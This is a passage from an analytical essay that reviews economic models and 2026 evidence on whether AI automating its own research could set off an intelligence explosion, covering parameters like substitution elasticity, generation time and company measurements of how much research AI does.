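Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.75 and $\varphi$ is 0.45. If researchers can easily replace computing, there is an explosion, because $\lambda + \varphi$ is 1.2, which is more than 1. In the moderate case, $\lambda$ is multiplied by $1 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of computing in research. With $\gamma$ at one half, the sum is only about 0.83, and progress slows. If researchers cannot easily replace computing, an explosion requires $\varphi$ alone to exceed 1. A $\varphi$ that high would make progress accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

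These conditions describe the eventual outcome, and a loop that fails could still achieve a lot first. When $\sigma$ is below 1, scarce computing limits research effort, but the limit depends heavily on the value of $\sigma$. If computing and researchers start with equal weight, unlimited researchers would raise effective effort about threefold when $\sigma$ is 0.6 and 512-fold when it is 0.9.

To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and measured how much the companies shifted from staff to computing as wages rose relative to the price of computing. The shift was large, and they estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, which would allow the feedback loop to continue.

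They then accounted for the growth of the models themselves. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model, the number of such experiments a company can afford matters more than its raw computing power. Calculations became much cheaper over the decade, but full-sized experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than prices fell. Companies therefore spent a growing share of their money on computing because they could not do without these experiments. The estimate of $\sigma$ in this version was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

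We can't tell from the data which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The definitions may differ, but such a large gap shows that outsiders know little about research computing, the most important input here.

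### Research tasks that only people can do

The models so far assume that AI can do everything a researcher does. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do, and assumes that extra work on one task cannot fully make up for a lack of work on another. AI progress then helps by reducing the computing AI needs for the tasks it already does, which Tadepalli calls efficiency, and by letting AI do more of the tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability.

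Suppose a 1% improvement in technology raises efficiency by $\eta$% and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by $\mu$%. With a fixed number of chips and human researchers, an explosion requires both

$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{1-\varphi} > 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)(1-\varphi)} > 1$$

where $\sigma$ is now the elasticity between tasks and is below 1. The left-hand condition means that each doubling of the total research done must more than double the AI labour available from the same chips. The right-hand one concerns the ceiling that the human-only tasks place on research. Each doubling of total research must more than double that ceiling. At Tadepalli's main value for $\sigma$, 0.61, halving the human-only share raises the ceiling nearly sixfold.

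Rapid progress in either efficiency or capability alone is not enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves quickly, AI finishes its own tasks almost at once, and progress is limited by how fast people do theirs. Rapid gains in capability alone force developers to spread the same computing over more and more tasks. People always keep some of the work in the model, but growth can still become infinite if their share shrinks fast enough.

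Tadepalli estimated the efficiency ratio at 1.07, because efficiency had risen about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of AI companies grew about 2.4-fold, and the capability ratio at 3.45, based on METR's time horizons. Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

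The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, and the evidence for it conflicts badly. One study estimated that efficiency grew 3.2-fold a year. Another, by Gundlach and colleagues, accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but found that nearly all of it came from changes whose benefit depends on the model's scale. The remaining changes improved efficiency by only about 9% a year. At that rate the efficiency ratio would be about 0.1, and a loop running on a fixed number of chips would soon die out.

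The capability estimate has a different weakness, because Tadepalli took its mix of short and long tasks from METR's test, where a program checks every answer, rather than from the messier work inside AI companies. With that mix, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. The model also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could make an explosion harder, and AI with better research judgement than any person, which could make it easier.

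### How an explosion could end

In equations like these, feedback is instantaneous, but a developer has to build and train an improved AI before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this process the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of improvements can happen by any given date, and $A$ cannot become infinite by then, however large each improvement is.

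Suppose each generation of AI is 50% better than the last, the first takes six months to develop, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. With no minimum development time, infinitely many generations would fit into 30 months. If each generation takes at least a month, then after 30 months the AI is about 195 times better than at the start. From then on it improves by 50% a month, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

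Ord thinks the loop in which AI improves AI probably has a minimum length. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that manages its own work, but they improve only a small part of the system and would soon stop producing gains. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Ord therefore expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the loop, continue at a faster exponential rate once the loop can get no shorter, and finally level off.

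An intelligence explosion could level off far below any limit on intelligence itself. The best possible silicon chip may be much worse than other kinds of hardware could be, and the best possible neural network much worse than other kinds of program. Training data may contain too little about some subjects. An AI might also reach a dead end because of how its developers designed the first version, so explosions that started from different systems could end at different levels.

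Cunningham and colleagues describe a smaller version, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no computing at all, overall efficiency only doubles. They also separate the narrow abilities needed to improve AI from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. AI could become very good at reducing the computing that training needs, where a program can measure success, while improving much less at work that is hard to check. This is the problem of transfer again, and it would limit the effects of an explosion in efficiency on the rest of the economy.

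None of this shows where the levelling off would begin, and it may be far away. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that language models need roughly 100,000 times as much computing to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. Matching the brain would take about 17 doublings of efficiency, and they think the limit is well beyond that. However, the 100,000 figure assumes that a future model trained with about $10^{29}$ calculations would be as capable as a person, which nobody had shown.

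### A century of progress in ten years

Progress can be very fast without accelerating forever. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, each year would still bring a decade of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that getting a century of technological progress in ten years would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, or roughly a doubling every year.

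They applied the same growth equation to technology as a whole, with $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\varphi = -1.4$, based on the work of Bloom and colleagues. In the past, research effort grew by about 4% a year and technology improved by 1.25% a year. Making progress ten times as fast immediately would take $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5, times as many researchers. Problems would then also get harder ten times as fast, so maintaining that pace would require research effort to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. In total, research effort would have to increase by a factor of a little over 600 (21.5 × 29).

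With these exponents, $\lambda+\varphi$ is −0.65, far too low for an explosion. The estimate requires only a large supply of AI researchers, from whatever source. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the amount of research AI can do is growing at least 25-fold a year, because each year running AI takes a tenth as much computing and the computing available for it grows 2.5-fold. Even with Tadepalli's lower figure for efficiency, growth would be about sixfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case assumes fivefold growth a year, starting when AI matches the combined effort of human researchers, and yields more than 300 years of progress in a decade.

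The weakest assumption is that thinking, rather than slow experiments such as drug trials, limits the pace of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that faster progress in some fields could make up for slower progress in others, that simulations could replace many experiments, and that abundant AI researchers could design the remaining experiments far better. These arguments are good reasons to expect a large acceleration in mathematics and software. They are less convincing for medicine, and a century of progress "on average" might include very little of the progress people most want.

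The result also depends on how the equation relates progress to research effort. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast, even if problems never get harder. They acknowledge that the case is no longer clear if problems do get harder.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

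Most of the direct evidence comes from AI companies themselves. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it was giving Claude a growing share of its AI development. It described recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its own successor without human help, and wrote, "We are not there yet".

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's software, review became the new constraint because people could not review code as fast as Claude produced it. This fits Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding that coding activity rose far more than software releases.

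Anthropic published a broader measure in September. Favaro and Wright's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) divides the company's research on its models into 378 kinds of task, weights them by staff time and rates how far AI has automated each. By this measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings and did not publish the list of tasks, so outsiders cannot check the result.

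The share of work that Claude led rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, which is fast but slower than Tadepalli's model would suggest. The share Claude did not lead fell by about a quarter, while Tadepalli's inputs imply that the share only people could do should have fallen by about 70%. Using Anthropic's slower rate would reduce the capability ratio from 3.45 to about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion. The two measures differ, since AI may be able to do a task long before a company lets it take the lead. But the comparison suggests that the capability condition is less certain to be met than the simulations imply.

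The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about 150 dollars in June and roughly 600 dollars in late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The figures show that researchers found the tools worth using, or at least that the company was willing to pay for them. But spending is an input to research, so it is weak evidence of how much faster the research went.

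Measures of the results have moved much less. Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose only slightly faster from GPT-5 to Astra than it has on average since 2024. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Naam judged OpenAI's results on real research tasks to be flat.

AI may have helped even though progress stayed steady. Without it, progress might have slowed as problems got harder, just as Moore's law kept its pace only because far more people worked on it. Any help also takes time to show up, because a better training method found in August affects the public record only after the company has trained, tested and released a model. Still, the steady pace counts against the claim that an explosion was already under way in the summer of 2026.

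Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the loop directly. They calculated that progress would accelerate without outside help if each extra point on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that each point had added about 9% since coding agents came into use. The index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. At that pace, a 9% gain per point would make research about 3.6 times as productive every year, compared with about eight times for a 15% gain. The loop can therefore change how researchers work and still be too weak to sustain itself.

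They also found signs that the gain per point was rising, so they did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. In a note for METR, two of them called the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. Its inputs are partly guesses because AI companies publish little about their research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power the companies use to run AI as researchers.
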